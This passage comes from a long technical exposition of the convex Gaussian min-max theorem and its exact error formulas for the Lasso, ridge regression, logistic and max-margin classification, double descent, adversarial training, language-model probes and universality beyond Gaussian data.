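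The equation for β relates the residuals to the prediction error. The residual vector has length β√n, and γ times the probability is k/n, where k is the number of non-zero fitted coefficients. So the root mean squared residual equals the root mean squared prediction error times 1 − k/n. In least squares k = p, so the factor is 1 − γ, as in the example above.

### One instance in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 samples and 500 parameters, with σ = 1. Fifty coefficients have size 5 in the rescaled units (about 0.158 in the original units), and the rest are zero. The equations are easiest to solve with the threshold set to aτ for a fixed a. The equation for τ then has τ as its only unknown, and the equation for β gives the corresponding penalty, λ = aβ√n.

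For a = 1.5, a zero coefficient survives thresholding with probability 0.134 and contributes 0.0457τ² to the average squared error. A coefficient of size 5 contributes 3.25τ², mostly because the threshold pulls it down. Hence

τ² = 1 + 0.5·(0.9 × 0.0457 + 0.1 × 3.25)·τ²,

which gives τ² = 1.224 and a squared error of 0.224. The Lasso keeps about 110 coefficients, β is 1.106 × (1 − 0.110) = 0.985, and λ is 46.7. Other thresholds give the remaining rows:

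| λ | Squared error ‖w‖² | Non-zero coefficients | Of these, truly zero | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 500 | 450 | 0.50 |
| 12.3 | 0.34 | 328 | 278 | 0.60 |
| 28.0 | 0.20 | 193 | 143 | 0.78 |
| 46.7 | 0.22 | 110 | 60 | 0.97 |
| 68.1 | 0.34 | 70 | 20 | 1.16 |

The error is lowest, at about 0.20, near λ = 33. At that penalty the Lasso still keeps more than twice as many features with true coefficients of zero as features with nonzero ones, so the penalty that predicts best is a poor choice for identifying the features that matter. The residual rises steadily with λ, so it can't be used on its own to find the best penalty. Dividing the mean squared residual by (1 − k/n)² gives τ², the prediction error on a new sample, which is lowest at the best penalty. In the row for λ = 46.7, this gives 0.969/0.890² = 1.224.

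### The general theorem

Thrampoulidis and colleagues carried out this recipe for a general convex loss ℓ and a general convex penalty f. In the rescaled units, the fit minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ) + μΣⱼ f(√n·θⱼ).

For a general loss, the noise vector no longer combines with g into a single length, and the reduction uses the square-root identity twice, once for the samples and once for the coefficients. Two lengths and two auxiliary scalars remain, so the limit is a saddle problem in four variables. The reduction also swaps a minimum and a maximum in the auxiliary problem, where Sion's theorem does not apply, but the swap provably changes the value by an amount that vanishes in the limit.

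The four unknowns are the error α, the noise level s that the coefficients see, and two scalars κ and ν. Let prox_f(x; t) be the proximal operator of f at x with parameter t. Draw a true coefficient B, a noise value ε and an independent standard Gaussian Z, and define

- b̂ = prox_f(B + sZ; μ/ν), which stands for a fitted coefficient,
- v = αZ − ε, the error that the fit would make on a new sample,
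- r = prox_ℓ(v; κ), which stands for a training residual.

With b̂′ and r′ for the derivatives of the two proximal operators in their first argument, the equations are

α² = γ·E[(b̂ − B)²],

κν = γ·E[b̂′],

κν = 1 − E[r′],

(sκν)² = E[(v − r)²].

For the squared loss, r = v/(1 + κ), so κ measures how strongly a sample pulls the fit towards itself. The system then reduces to the two Lasso equations, with s = τ and ν = β/τ.

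The theorem states that the squared error ‖w‖² converges in probability to α², under these conditions:

- The matrix G is Gaussian and independent of both the noise and the true coefficients.
- The noise values are independent draws from one distribution, and so are the rescaled coefficients, which have finite variance.
- The slopes of ℓ at cZ + ε and of f at cZ + B have finite mean square for every constant c.
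- The noise has finite variance, or ℓ grows at most linearly.
- The loss has a corner somewhere, or a stretch on which its slope strictly increases.
- The noise is not constant, and the set of minimising α in the saddle problem is bounded.

Neither the loss nor the penalty has to be smooth. The absolute loss |v| with Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance, meets the conditions. The boundedness condition is the hardest to check in advance, and the theorem gives no general criterion for checking it. For unpenalised fits, it requires at least as many samples as parameters. Thrampoulidis and colleagues solve the equations by iterating them from a starting guess. This converged in their experiments, but they did not prove that it always does.

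Ridge regression shows what the formulas are good for. With the squared loss and ‖θ₀‖ = 1, the smallest error over all penalty strengths is

½( 1 − σ² − 1/γ + √((1 − 1/γ)² + 2σ²(1 + 1/γ) + σ⁴) ).

For σ = 1 this is 0.41, 0.55 and 0.59 at γ = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 1, 4 and 9 for least squares. The best penalty is λ = pσ²/‖θ₀‖². If the true coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, no estimator does better in the limit.

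The theorem can also be used to compare losses fairly. In a simulation with 768 parameters and five runs per point, Thrampoulidis and colleagues added Gaussian noise to only a tenth of the samples. The absolute loss with an ℓ1 penalty was much more accurate than the Lasso when the penalty strength was well chosen, and with enough samples it recovered the coefficients exactly, which no fit with the squared loss can do when there is noise. But the Lasso was more accurate over a fairly wide range of other penalty strengths, so which loss is better depends on how well the penalty can be tuned. Predicted and simulated errors agreed closely, both here and in a test with 1,024 parameters, heavy-tailed Cauchy noise and the Huber loss.

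### Choosing the penalty from the data

The limits so far hold for a penalty λ fixed in advance. In practice people choose λ using the data, and a formula that holds with high probability for each fixed λ might fail at the chosen one. *The distribution of the Lasso* shows that, with high probability, the fitted and true coefficients follow the soft-thresholding description at every λ in a fixed interval at once, so the description also holds for a λ chosen from the data within that interval.

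The proof applies the theorem at each point on a fine grid of penalties. For a λ between two grid points, the Lasso solution is nearly optimal for the problem at a neighbouring grid point. A local stability result shows that any vector whose coefficients deviate from the prediction has an objective value clearly above the minimum, so near-minimisers must also follow the prediction. Convexity alone does not guarantee this stability, because the Lasso objective can be flat in some directions when p exceeds n.

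The number of non-zero coefficients needs a separate argument, because a tiny change in a vector can change how many of its entries are exactly zero. The proof uses the vector Gᵀ(y − Gθ̂)/λ, whose entries are ±1 wherever a fitted coefficient is non-zero. This vector solves another min-max problem, to which the theorem also applies.

The true coefficients must lie in a set of approximately sparse vectors. For exactly sparse vectors, the error formula holds uniformly as long as the fraction of non-zero coefficients stays below a critical value, which is also the threshold for exact recovery by ℓ1 minimisation from noiseless data. The guarantee holds for each θ₀ separately. It cannot hold for all of them on a single dataset, because someone who had seen G could place the non-zero coefficients on columns that happen to be nearly dependent, making the error larger than predicted.

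As a result, three ways of choosing λ are provably near-optimal: minimising the estimate of τ from the residuals and k, minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate (the mean squared residual plus 2σ²k/n), and cross-validation. Cross-validation with a fixed number of folds K comes within an error of order 1/√K, because it fits on slightly fewer samples. In simulations with 8,000 parameters, σ = 0.2 and a tenth of the coefficients non-zero, all three performed about equally well. The standard theoretical choice, σ√(2 log p) in those units, gave errors two to three times larger over a broad range of sample sizes.

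### Correlated features and hypothesis tests

Real features are correlated, and soft thresholding one coordinate at a time is then no longer the right description. Celentano, Montanari and Wei (2020), in *The Lasso with general Gaussian designs with applications to hypothesis testing*, extend the result to features with any covariance matrix Σ whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. The Lasso now behaves like another Lasso with only p observations,

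Σ^(1/2)b + τ·(standard Gaussian noise),

and the known matrix Σ^(1/2) in place of the random one. Two equations of the same form fix τ and the factor 1 − k/n. When Σ is the identity, the problem separates and soft thresholding returns. The probability of a deviation larger than ε is at most (C/ε²)·exp(−cnε⁴), which becomes small only when ε is well above n^(−1/4). This is the resolution limit of the localisation argument again.

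Their main application is to confidence intervals. The Lasso shrinks coefficients, so its estimates are biased, and a standard remedy adds back a multiple of the correlation between features and residuals. For uncorrelated features, the corrected or "debiased" estimate is

θ̂ᵈ = θ̂ + Gᵀ(y − Gθ̂)/(n − k).

The optimality conditions of the Lasso imply that for any multiple c, soft-thresholding θ̂ + cGᵀ(y − Gθ̂) at level cλ gives back θ̂. By the scalar equations, c = 1/(n − k) is the multiple for which the vector before thresholding looks like the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise, with variance τ²/n in each coordinate. Earlier constructions used c = 1/n. In the instance above with λ = 46.7, that would bias each rescaled coefficient of size 5 by about −0.18, against a noise level of 1.11.

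The bias grows when k is a larger share of n. Celentano and colleagues simulated a small example with 25 samples and 100 correlated parameters, 20 of them non-zero. The debiased estimates followed the predicted Gaussian distribution with the corrected multiple and clearly departed from it with the older one. The corrected intervals have the right coverage on average over all coordinates, but the proof does not guarantee coverage for one particular coordinate. For that, they construct a different test, which refits the model without that coordinate. Its p-values are exact for every n and p.

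Geneticists can use debiased estimates to measure heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. Song, Lin and Sur (2024), in *HEDE*, start from the fact that ‖θ̂ᵈ‖² exceeds ‖θ₀‖² by about pτ²/n. In the running instance, ‖θ̂ᵈ‖² would be about 1.86, and subtracting 0.61 gives the true value, 1.25. They average a debiased Lasso and a debiased ridge estimate, because the Lasso is more efficient when few genetic variants matter and ridge regression when many do. Both estimates come from the same data, so the method also needs the covariance of their errors, which they get using earlier work by Celentano and Montanari. The min-max theorem provides the uniform bounds needed to choose both penalties from the data. They applied the method to height and body mass index in the UK Biobank.

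### Fits that interpolate the data

When γ is above 1, many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly. The scalar function from the least-squares example, max(0, √n·√(α² + σ²) − α√p), is then zero for every α ≥ σ/√(γ − 1). The theorem correctly predicts a zero residual, but it does not determine the error until we specify which perfect fit we mean. A common choice is the fit with the smallest norm, which is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero and of gradient descent on the squared loss when started from zero.

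Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, describe the distribution of this estimator. It behaves like a ridge regression with a positive penalty t, although the analyst has imposed none. If s₁, …, s_p are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, t solves

n = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + t).

For uncorrelated features with unit variance, t = γ − 1, so each fitted coefficient looks like the true one plus noise, divided by γ. Combining this with τ² = σ² + ‖w‖² gives

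‖w‖² = ‖θ₀‖²(1 − 1/γ)² + (σ² + ‖w‖²)/γ,

and hence ‖w‖² = ‖θ₀‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1). With γ = 2 and ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 the error is 1.5. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 1, so the implicit penalty does not by itself make interpolation a good idea.

The description holds uniformly over ridge penalties from zero up to any fixed value, and Han and Xu extend it to non-Gaussian features. It covers the whole distribution, so it can predict errors in norms other than the Euclidean one, which depend on the singular vectors of the data matrix as well as its singular values. Cross-validation chooses the penalty to minimise prediction error, but Han and Xu prove that for most true coefficient vectors it also nearly minimises the estimation error and the error on the training inputs. It also leads to valid confidence intervals of the shortest possible length. All these criteria have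 nearly the same best penalty, λ = pσ²/‖θ₀‖².

### When the error goes to zero

Exact limits in the proportional regime describe errors that stay away from zero. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO*, from October 2026, covers the Lasso when p exceeds n and the error is small, with uncorrelated features of possibly unequal variance. Its main method, Feature Space Decomposition, splits the coefficients into those large enough to escape the penalty and the rest. For features of unit variance, let J be the set of coefficients with |θ₀ⱼ| > λ/n. With high probability the squared error lies between two constant multiples of

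σ²|J|/n + (λ/n)²|J| + Σ_{j∉J} θ₀ⱼ² + σ²d/(n − d).

The terms are, in order, the error from estimating the large coefficients from noisy data, the bias from shrinking them, the signal lost by ignoring the small ones, and the noise that passes the threshold. The last term is the least-squares formula σ²p/(n − p) with p replaced by an effective number of parameters d. Here d is the number of coefficients outside J times the average of (|Z| − a)², counted as zero when |Z| ≤ a, where the threshold a depends on λ. This average was 0.0457 at a = 1.5 in the worked instance.

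These bounds apply to a particular θ₀ and don't require sparsity. The textbook rate for s non-zero coefficients, σ²s·log(p)/n up to a constant, is the worst case, and the true error can be much smaller when those coefficients are small. The bounds also imply that the Lasso can reach the best possible rate without any sparsity in settings where ridge regression does not, for example when the feature variances decay polynomially and the signal is smooth enough.

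The conditions also require J to contain at least one but fewer than n/100 coefficients, and λ to be at least σ√n. For unit variances, the upper bound excludes a band of penalties around σ√(n·log(p/n)) whose upper end is 2¹⁷ times its lower end. "Sharp" means that the upper and lower bounds match up to unspecified constants. They give the rate at which the error falls, while the scalar equations give its actual value.

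## What does it establish about classification?

A linear classifier predicts a label, +1 or −1, from the sign of xᵀw. In this section w is the weight vector, not the error of a fit. If some w gives every training sample the correct sign, the data are separable. Separability determines whether logistic regression has a solution. The margin of a unit vector w is the smallest value of yᵢxᵢᵀw over the samples, where yᵢ is the label of sample i.

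### Fitting random labels

If the labels are coin flips independent of the features, then deciding whether some unit vector w reaches a margin of κ is the perceptron storage problem with unit-length weights. We solved this above for κ = 0, and the same min-max problem gives the answer for every larger margin.

For κ > 0 we can again replace the unit sphere with the ball ‖w‖ ≤ 1, because stretching a shorter vector to length 1 only increases a positive margin. If we also restrict u ≥ 0 to the ball ‖u‖ ≤ 1, both sets are convex, so both halves of the theorem apply. The margin κ is attainable when the problem has value zero.

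Maximising the auxiliary objective over u and then pointing w against h leaves a minimum over the length α of w:

min over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of max( 0, ‖(κ + αg)₊‖ − α‖h‖ ),

where the subscript + sets negative entries to zero. Dividing by √n gives, in the limit, √E[(κ + αZ)₊²] − α√γ, with Z a standard Gaussian number. This equals α times √E[(κ/α + Z)₊²] − √γ, and the second factor is smallest at α = 1. So the margin κ is attainable, with high probability, when

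p/n > E[(κ + Z)₊²],

and unattainable when p/n is smaller. The right-hand side is 0.5 at κ = 0, 1.04 at κ = 0.5, 1.92 at κ = 1 and 4.99 at κ = 2.

The value 0.5 matches the capacity of two samples per weight that Cover found by counting in 1965. Cover's argument also shows that the probability of separating n randomly labelled samples with p weights is exactly the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. With 1,000 weights, separation is almost certain for 1,800 samples, but its probability is only about 1 in 100,000 for 2,200 samples. Gardner calculated the maximum margin in 1988 with non-rigorous methods from physics, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the result in 2003.

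### Labels that carry a signal

Useful labels depend on the features, and this seems to rule out the theorem, which requires everything outside uᵀGw to be independent of G. A decomposition of G solves the problem. Suppose the label depends on x only through xᵀθ₀, let e be the unit vector along θ₀, and let s = Ge. Then

G = s eᵀ + G⊥,

where G⊥ acts only on directions perpendicular to e. The labels depend on s and on extra randomness, so G⊥ is independent of them. We fix s and the labels, and apply the theorem to G⊥ alone.

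Split w in the same way, into a component a along e and a perpendicular part of length b. These are the two order parameters. Let T be the label times the corresponding entry of s, so that T tends to be positive when the labels are informative. For a sample that played no part in training, the label times the score xᵀw behaves like aT + bZ. The earlier calculation then shows that the margin κ is attainable when some a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1 satisfy

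E[(κ − aT − bZ)₊²] < γb².

The test error is the probability that aT + bZ is negative. If ϑ is the angle between w and θ₀, so that cos ϑ = a/√(a² + b²), then

test error = P( T cos ϑ + Z sin ϑ ≤ 0 ).

The test error depends on w only through its angle ϑ with θ₀, because rescaling w does not change any predicted sign. If the label is exactly the sign of xᵀθ₀, the error is ϑ/π.

Letting κ go to zero and writing c = a/b gives the separability threshold:

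γ* = min over c ≥ 0 of E[(Z − cT)₊²].

For random labels, the minimum is at c = 0 and equals 1/2. Informative labels lower this minimum because the classifier can use the signal to fit them.

As p/n falls to the threshold γ*, the test error of the max-margin classifier tends to γ* itself. At the minimising c the derivative vanishes, so E[T(Z − cT)₊] = 0 and γ* = E[Z(Z − cT)₊]. By Gaussian integration by parts, this equals P(Z > cT), which is the test error of a classifier with a/b = c. For example, if the data only just become separable at 3 parameters per 10 samples, the max-margin classifier is wrong on 30% of new samples. γ* is therefore never below the smallest error that any classifier can achieve.

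### Logistic regression

In the logistic model, P(y = +1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ₀)), and the maximum-likelihood fit minimises Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢxᵢᵀw) with ℓ(v) = log(1 + exp(−v)). If the data are separable, scaling up a separating vector moves the loss towards zero without reaching it, so no minimiser exists. Candès and Sur found the separability threshold for this model. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) extended their result to other label probabilities.

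When ‖θ₀‖ = √5, for example, the formula gives γ* ≈ 0.326, so a model with 500 parameters needs more than about 1,535 samples for a maximum-likelihood fit to exist.

When a fit exists, it is biased. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, used the theorem to describe the fit with a penalty (nλ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the penalty per sample. Let v = aT + bZ be the label times the score on a new sample. Let r be the proximal operator of ℓ at v with parameter t, which stands for the same quantity on a training sample. Rewritten in these terms, their equations for a, b and t are

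E[(r − v)²] = γb²,

E[T(r − v)] = λta,

E[r′] = 1 − γ + λt,

where r′ is the derivative of r with respect to v. The difference r − v is positive, because training on a sample pushes its score towards the correct sign. The fitted vector is then close to αθ₀ plus Gaussian noise of total length b, with α = a/‖θ₀‖.

At λ = 0 these are the equations that Sur and Candès had derived for maximum likelihood. With ‖θ₀‖ = √5 and five samples per parameter, they give α ≈ 1.50 and b ≈ 2.12. If a patient's true log-odds of an illness are 2, a probability of 88%, the fitted log-odds will centre on 3, a probability of 95%, with added noise of standard deviation 2.12. The classifier is wrong on 26.5% of new patients, compared with 20.5% if θ₀ were known. Dividing the coefficients by α removes the bias and makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, but it does not change the predicted labels.

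With a penalty, the fit exists for every γ. Salehi and colleagues calculate that increasing λ lowers both α and b, which reduces the noise but increases shrinkage, and that the mean squared error is smallest at an intermediate λ. Averages over 100 simulated datasets with 250 parameters and ‖θ₀‖ = 1 closely matched these predictions.

Salehi and colleagues also treated general convex penalties that act on each coefficient separately, which require six equations in six unknowns. For the ℓ1 penalty, each fitted coefficient again behaves like a soft-thresholded noisy version of the true one, so the equations also predict how often the fit keeps a useless feature or drops a useful one. The theorem assumes that the system has a unique solution. In their experiments, they solved it by repeated substitution, which converged.

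### Max-margin classifiers

When the data are separable, a natural choice is the separator with the largest margin. Gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges in direction to this classifier. In *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, Liang and Sur (2020) analyse a version of boosting that converges to its counterpart for the ℓ1 norm.

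Finding the maximum margin means finding the largest κ for which the attainability condition has a solution. The a and b at that κ give the test error. The calculation is simplest for a Gaussian mixture, in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud with unit variance, centred at μ for one label and at −μ for the other. Then T is Gaussian with mean ρ = ‖μ‖ and variance 1. Writing m = κ − ρ cos ϑ, the optimum satisfies

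E[(m + Z)₊²] = γ sin²ϑ and ρE[(m + Z)₊] = γ cos ϑ,

and the test error is P(Z > ρ cos ϑ). For ρ = 1, where the best possible error is 15.9%, these equations give:

| p/n | Largest margin, random labels | Largest margin, mixture | Test error, max-margin | Test error, class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | not separable | 0 | 27.0% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 29.8% | 24.0% |
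| 2 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 32.0% | 28.2% |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 34.7% | 32.7% |

The last column is for a much simpler classifier, the average of the samples after multiplying each by its label. This average equals μ plus noise of length √γ, so cos ϑ = ρ/√(ρ² + γ). A ridge-penalised logistic fit has the same direction when the penalty is very large. The average beats the max-margin classifier at every ratio for these round clouds, so fitting the training labels perfectly gives a worse classifier here.

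The margin and the test error rise together in the table, although a large margin is usually taken as a sign of a good classifier. Montanari and colleagues found the same pattern for logistic labels. They compared the true error with a standard bound, which is 4√γ/κ for uncorrelated features. Even without the factor 4, the bound exceeds 1 at every ratio, so it does not constrain the error rate. In this regime the margin mostly reflects how much freedom p weights give to fit the labels, and random labels have large margins too.

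Their predictions of the margin and the error agreed closely with simulations using 800 parameters and 20 datasets per point. Their theorem also covers correlated features, where the limit involves three scalar equations. The hardest step was proving that these equations have only one solution. They did this by constructing an infinite-dimensional convex problem with the same optimality conditions.

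The mixture calculation requires both clouds to have the same covariance. Otherwise, w multiplies two Gaussian matrices in different ways, and no change of variables merges them into one. Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024) proved an extended theorem for this case in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*.

### Double descent

In many machine-learning experiments, test error falls as the model grows, then rises until the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In the table above, test error only increases, because ρ stays at 1 however many features the model has, so adding parameters never adds information.

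Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, studied logistic regression trained by gradient descent on a subset of the relevant features. The classifier has the test error of the maximum-likelihood fit below the separability threshold and of the max-margin classifier above it. They used the theorem to derive both errors and joined them into one curve, which shows double descent. Their simulations confirmed the curve.

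The Gaussian mixture gives a concrete case. Let there be 2n useful features that share the signal equally, with ρ = 2 when the model uses all of them, and let any further features be pure noise. Solving the equations on each side of the threshold gives:

| p/n | Fit | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | maximum likelihood | 32.5% |
| 0.33 (threshold) | barely separable | 33.1% |
| 0.5 | max-margin | 28.2% |
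| 1 | max-margin | 18.2% |
| 2 | max-margin | 8.2% |
| 4 | max-margin | 10.4% |

The error would be 50% with no features. As features are added, it falls, rises slightly, falls again and then rises once the useful features run out. The peak is much milder than in regression, because an informative classifier is wrong at most half the time. The error of unpenalised least squares, by contrast, grows without limit as p approaches n. Montanari and colleagues point out that the classification error therefore need not fall after the threshold at all. In their simulation with 400 samples and 800 useful features, the error was lowest when the model used exactly those 800.

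Montanari and colleagues also studied a two-layer neural network whose first layer has random, fixed weights and turns each d-dimensional input into p features. The max-margin rule sets the second layer. The predicted test error falls steadily as p grows. In the very wide limit, the classifier fits every training label but behaves like a linear classifier on the original inputs that tolerates some margin violations. The proof covers Gaussian features with the same covariances as the network's features. Montanari and colleagues conjectured that the network itself has the same limit, and simulations with inputs of dimension 200 and 400 agreed.

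### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to cause a wrong prediction, and adversarial training fits the model to such altered inputs. Suppose the attacker can move x by any vector of length at most ε. The worst move lowers yxᵀw by ε‖w‖, so training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢxᵢᵀw − ε‖w‖).

The objective no longer contains the inner maximisation over attacks, and it is still convex because ℓ is convex and decreasing. In the min-max form, the attack adds the term ε‖w‖Σᵢuᵢ with every uᵢ ≥ 0. This term is convex in w, linear in u and independent of G, so the theorem applies as before. Akhtiamov and colleagues cite Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's 2022 analysis of adversarial training among the theorem's applications.

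The error under attack is P(T cos ϑ + Z sin ϑ ≤ ε), which again depends only on the angle. In the mixture with ρ = 1 and γ = 1, an attack with ε = 0.5 raises the error of the max-margin classifier from 29.8% to 48.8%, and that of the class average from 24.0% to 41.8%. A classifier pointing along μ would have an error of 30.9% under the same attack.

Fitting the training labels robustly requires a margin of at least ε, so the margin formula also gives the number of parameters needed. For random labels and ε = 1, this is 1.92 parameters per sample, compared with 0.5 without an attack. When the data have a margin above ε, the max-margin separator is also the most robust one, since the attack lowers the margin of every unit vector by the same ε. This changes if the attacker can instead move each feature by up to ε, because the attack then lowers the margin by εΣⱼ|wⱼ|, which favours sparse classifiers.

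### Probes of language models

Researchers use logistic probes to test whether a language model's internal activations encode a concept, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. The activations have thousands of dimensions and labelled examples are often scarce, so p and n are of similar size. *RAPTOR* chooses the ridge penalty for each probe on held-out data. It reports that a linear classifier separated the training data perfectly in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset checked. A maximum-likelihood fit would not exist in those cases, so the penalty is essential.

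The theoretical part assumes uncorrelated Gaussian features and logistic labels, and it arrives at the three ridge equations of Salehi and colleagues. Accuracy then depends on the fit only through a/b, and λ affects it by changing that ratio. The theory implies that accuracy should depend on the number of examples mainly through n/p. It also predicts how stable the probe's direction is across samples, which matters because researchers add that direction to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. If two probes come from independent samples and their noise components are perpendicular, the cosine between them is about a²/(a² + b²).

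The test of the first part on real activations covered two models, three datasets, two layers and six training-set sizes. Between predicted and measured accuracy, the median rank correlation was 0.86 and the median linear correlation 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signal and noise in the accuracy formula were measured by comparing the probe's scores with those of a separately trained classifier, not computed by solving the three equations. The λ reported for each setting was also the one with the highest rank correlation. Accuracy normally rises with more data, so almost any prediction that also rises would correlate well over six points. The results support the Gaussian formula as a description of the trend, but do not show that the equations can predict a probe's accuracy in advance.

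The stability experiment also differs from the theory. It refitted each probe 20 times, each time after dropping a random 20% of the examples, and measured the average cosine between the resulting directions. The median over 18 settings was 0.90 for the tuned probes and 0.81 for logistic probes with a fixed penalty. Any two of these fits share most of their data, so their noise components are not independent and the cosine formula does not apply. Predicting this cosine requires the inner product of two fits to overlapping data, which the theorem does not provide when applied to each fit separately.

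On real activations, the class average was the most stable method, with a median cosine of 0.99, but at the best layer its accuracy was about four percentage points below that of the tuned probes, averaged over six models and six datasets. In the round Gaussian mixture, by contrast, it beats the max-margin classifier at every ratio. Correlated features are a likely reason for the difference, since the class average ignores correlations and a logistic fit can correct for them.

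## Which assumptions about data and model can be relaxed?

The theorem assumes a matrix G with independent Gaussian entries, a single random term uᵀGw, one parameter vector w and a convex-concave payoff. Real features are rarely Gaussian, datasets often combine several sources, many models predict several outputs at once, and neural network losses are usually not convex.

### Features that are not Gaussian

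Universality is the property that a limit computed for Gaussian data also holds for other data with the same means and covariances. Its proofs usually replace the data piece by piece, a method Lindeberg introduced in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, replace one row at a time. Let V_k be the minimum of the training objective when the first k samples have Gaussian rows and the others keep their original rows, so V_0 is the minimum for the original problem and V_n is the minimum for the Gaussian one. For a smooth bounded function f, the proof has to show that each swap changes the mean of f(V_k/p) by much less than 1/n, so that the total change over all n swaps is small.

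V_k and V_(k−1) differ only in sample k. Let w₋ be the minimiser for the other n − 1 samples. Adding a sample with row r raises the minimum by approximately the Moreau envelope of the loss at the score rᵀw₋, because the fit moves a little towards the new sample. The envelope's parameter depends, to leading order, only on the covariance of r. The new row is independent of w₋, so if no small group of coordinates of w₋ dominates the sum rᵀw₋, a central limit theorem makes the score nearly Gaussian, with the same variance whichever row we add. The two envelopes therefore have almost the same mean. Hu and Lu bound the effect of one swap by p^(−3/2), up to logarithms, so all n swaps together change the result by at most about p^(−1/2).

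This gives the limit of the training objective. To get the test error, one perturbs the objective by s times a quantity that determines that error, applies universality for each small s, and differentiates the limit at s = 0.

Hu and Lu require a strongly convex penalty, which limits how far the minimiser moves when one sample changes. *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions* (Han and Shen, 2022) drops this requirement for data with independent entries. If each coefficient error is of size 1/√n, an entry of the data matrix contributes about 1/√n to one of n loss terms. Replacing that entry by a Gaussian one with the same mean and variance changes the average loss only at third order, by about n^(−1) · n^(−3/2). Over np entries this adds up to about n^(−1/2), not counting the error from smoothing the minimum.

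Han and Shen's framework extends the localisation argument to non-Gaussian data. If keeping w outside a set S raises the optimal value for Gaussian data by a fixed amount per sample, the non-Gaussian minimiser also lies in S. This requires that no coefficient error be much larger than 1/√n, which Han and Shen prove for ridge regression, the Lasso and robust regression. The soft-thresholding description of the Lasso and the confidence intervals from the debiased Lasso therefore also hold for non-Gaussian data. Robust regression requires slightly more than six finite moments for the features and none for the noise.

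Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, also allow dependent entries, several parameter vectors and non-convex losses. They blend the original data matrix X with its Gaussian counterpart G, as sin(t)X + cos(t)G, and follow the minimum as t changes. Without convexity the minimiser can jump, so they bound the change in a smooth approximation of the minimum. They require the allowed parameter vectors to lie in a "domain of Gaussianity", a set on which the score xᵀw of a new sample x is close to Gaussian for every fixed w. The fitted scores on the training data are generally not Gaussian, even when the features are.

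The condition can fail even when the features have independent entries. Saeed and Montanari give an example in which each entry is ±1 with equal probability and the non-convex loss is zero when the score is exactly ±1. The vector w = (1, 0, …, 0) then has zero loss on every sample. With Gaussian features and enough samples per parameter, however, the minimum loss stays above a positive constant.

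### Where the Gaussian prediction fails

Matching means and covariances is not enough even for least squares. Suppose a sensor fails on a random half of the records and returns zeros for every feature, while the other records have independent Gaussian features with variance 2. Each record is an independent draw, and its features are uncorrelated with variance 1, just like a row of G. But only n/2 records carry information, and least squares on those gives

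‖w‖² = σ²γ/(1 − 2γ),

compared with σ²γ/(1 − γ) for Gaussian data. At γ = 0.25 these are 0.50σ² and 0.33σ². For a fixed w the score is zero half the time, so it is never close to Gaussian. Han and Shen construct a counterexample of the same general type. They trace the failure to the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, which the covariance of a single row does not determine when the entries within a row depend on one another.

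Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, study data that exclude such erratic rows. They require smooth functions of a sample to fluctuate little. Their description of the score on a new sample is

xᵀθ̂ ≈ xᵀμ + αZ,

where μ is the average of the fitted vector over training sets, α measures its fluctuations and Z is an independent standard Gaussian number. The second term is Gaussian whatever the features are, since it sums many small independent errors. The score as a whole is Gaussian exactly when xᵀμ is.

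In the main example, the features are independent with two-peaked distributions, the labels follow a linear model, and a model with 30 parameters is fit to 50 samples with a ridge penalty. With the squared loss, the Gaussian prediction of the error is correct even though the scores are visibly non-Gaussian. The prediction is wrong when some absolute loss is added to the squared loss.

The effect of a non-Gaussian feature depends on the loss. Suppose shrinkage leaves an error of size 1 in the coefficient of a single ±1 feature, and everything else adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, so the prediction error is ±1 + 0.5Z. The mean squared error is 1.25 whether the feature is ±1 or Gaussian with the same variance. The mean absolute error is 1.01 with the ±1 feature and 0.89 with the Gaussian one, and this difference affects a fit that minimises absolute error. If the same signal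 were spread evenly over hundreds of features, xᵀμ would be nearly Gaussian and the difference would almost disappear.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also found that a Gaussian approximation to the scores mispredicted a classifier's performance on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their formulas for α and μ rely on a version of the CGMT for non-Gaussian data that they conjecture but do not prove. For the score formula, they also assume that the fitted vector is approximately Gaussian.

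### Random features

The two-layer network from the discussion of double descent has a random, fixed first layer and computes θᵀσ(Fᵀx). Here x is an input of dimension d, F is the d × p weight matrix of the first layer and σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. Training adjusts only θ, so fitting this random-feature model is a convex problem with p features. The model approximates a network whose first layer barely changes during training, and it does not capture the learning of useful features.

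The features σ(Fᵀx) are neither Gaussian nor independent. Hu and Lu proved that, when n, p and d grow in proportion, they give the same training and test errors as the linear features

μ₀ + μ₁Fᵀx + μ₂ζ,

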